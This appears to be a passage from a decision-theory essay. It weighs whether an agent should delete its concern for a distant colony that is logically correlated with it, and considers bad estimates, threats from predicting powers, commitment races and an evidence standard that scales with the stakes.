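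Bad estimates can do harm. Suppose spending is better than saving by 2 at home and the choice does not affect the colony, but the agent estimates the effect on the colony as +20 half the time and −20 the other half. It saves in half the years and loses an average of 1 a year, while a pruned agent loses nothing. An agent that knew its estimates were worthless would average them out to zero and spend every year. The harm comes from overconfidence in the estimates. Pruning prevents that harm, but so would giving the estimates less weight.

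The threat problem is harder. If an agent cares about the colony, others can pressure it by threatening the colony. Suppose a distant power wants something done in the agent's region and can predict the agent's policy. It resolves to harm the colony unless it predicts that the agent will comply. Complying would lower the outcome's value to the agent by 5, and the harm would lower it by 40 (all numbers here are invented). If the agent is disposed to refuse, the power usually sees no point in the threat, but 10% of the time it mispredicts or acts out of spite and harms the colony.

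| Policy | Expected loss by the agent's present values |
|---|---|
| Keep the value and comply | 5 |
| Keep the value and refuse | 4 |
| Delete the value | 4 |

Deleting the value does no better than refusing, because the colony suffers just as often, even though the edited agent no longer minds. If the harm occurred 20% of the time, deletion would lose 8, while an agent that kept the value could comply and lose only 5. Deletion helps only if the agent would otherwise give in when it shouldn't, or if others wouldn't believe its refusal. But the agent also loses every beneficial tie, including the gains from compromise with agents who value different things.

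But an agent can't always refuse firmly. In the discussion under Dai's 2023 post, a commenter remarks that any sane decision theory would swerve when playing Chicken against a rock with "straight" written on it. A power that commits first, whatever it expects the agent to do, is like that rock. An agent that expected to meet many such powers, and few helpful copies, might reasonably decide that caring about the colony was a liability. But that decision would rest on a guess about who lives beyond the horizon, made with the same unreliable estimates that were supposed to be a reason for pruning.

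A compromise is to keep the colony in the utility function but let it affect decisions only when the agent has good reason to believe its choices are logically correlated with the ruler's. This saves most of the computation, limits the harm from bad estimates, and lets the agent disregard threats from powers it has only imagined. Unlike with deletion, the agent can still act on this value if it later proves that the ruler runs the agent's program, or if it settles the dispute about approximate copies.

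The rule needs a sensible standard of evidence. No signal will confirm a tie beyond the horizon, so an agent that waited for observational proof would behave exactly as if it had accepted the edit. A fixed probability cutoff is also a mistake. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a tied ruler and a colony worth 4,000, the distant part was 20 against a local difference of 2, so an agent that ignored every tie below 50% would lose an expected 18. A standard that depends on the stakes avoids this loss, but it brings back the wager by letting in small probabilities of enormous stakes. An exact copy would adopt the same standard, so the agent should choose one that it would want the ruler to apply on the same evidence.
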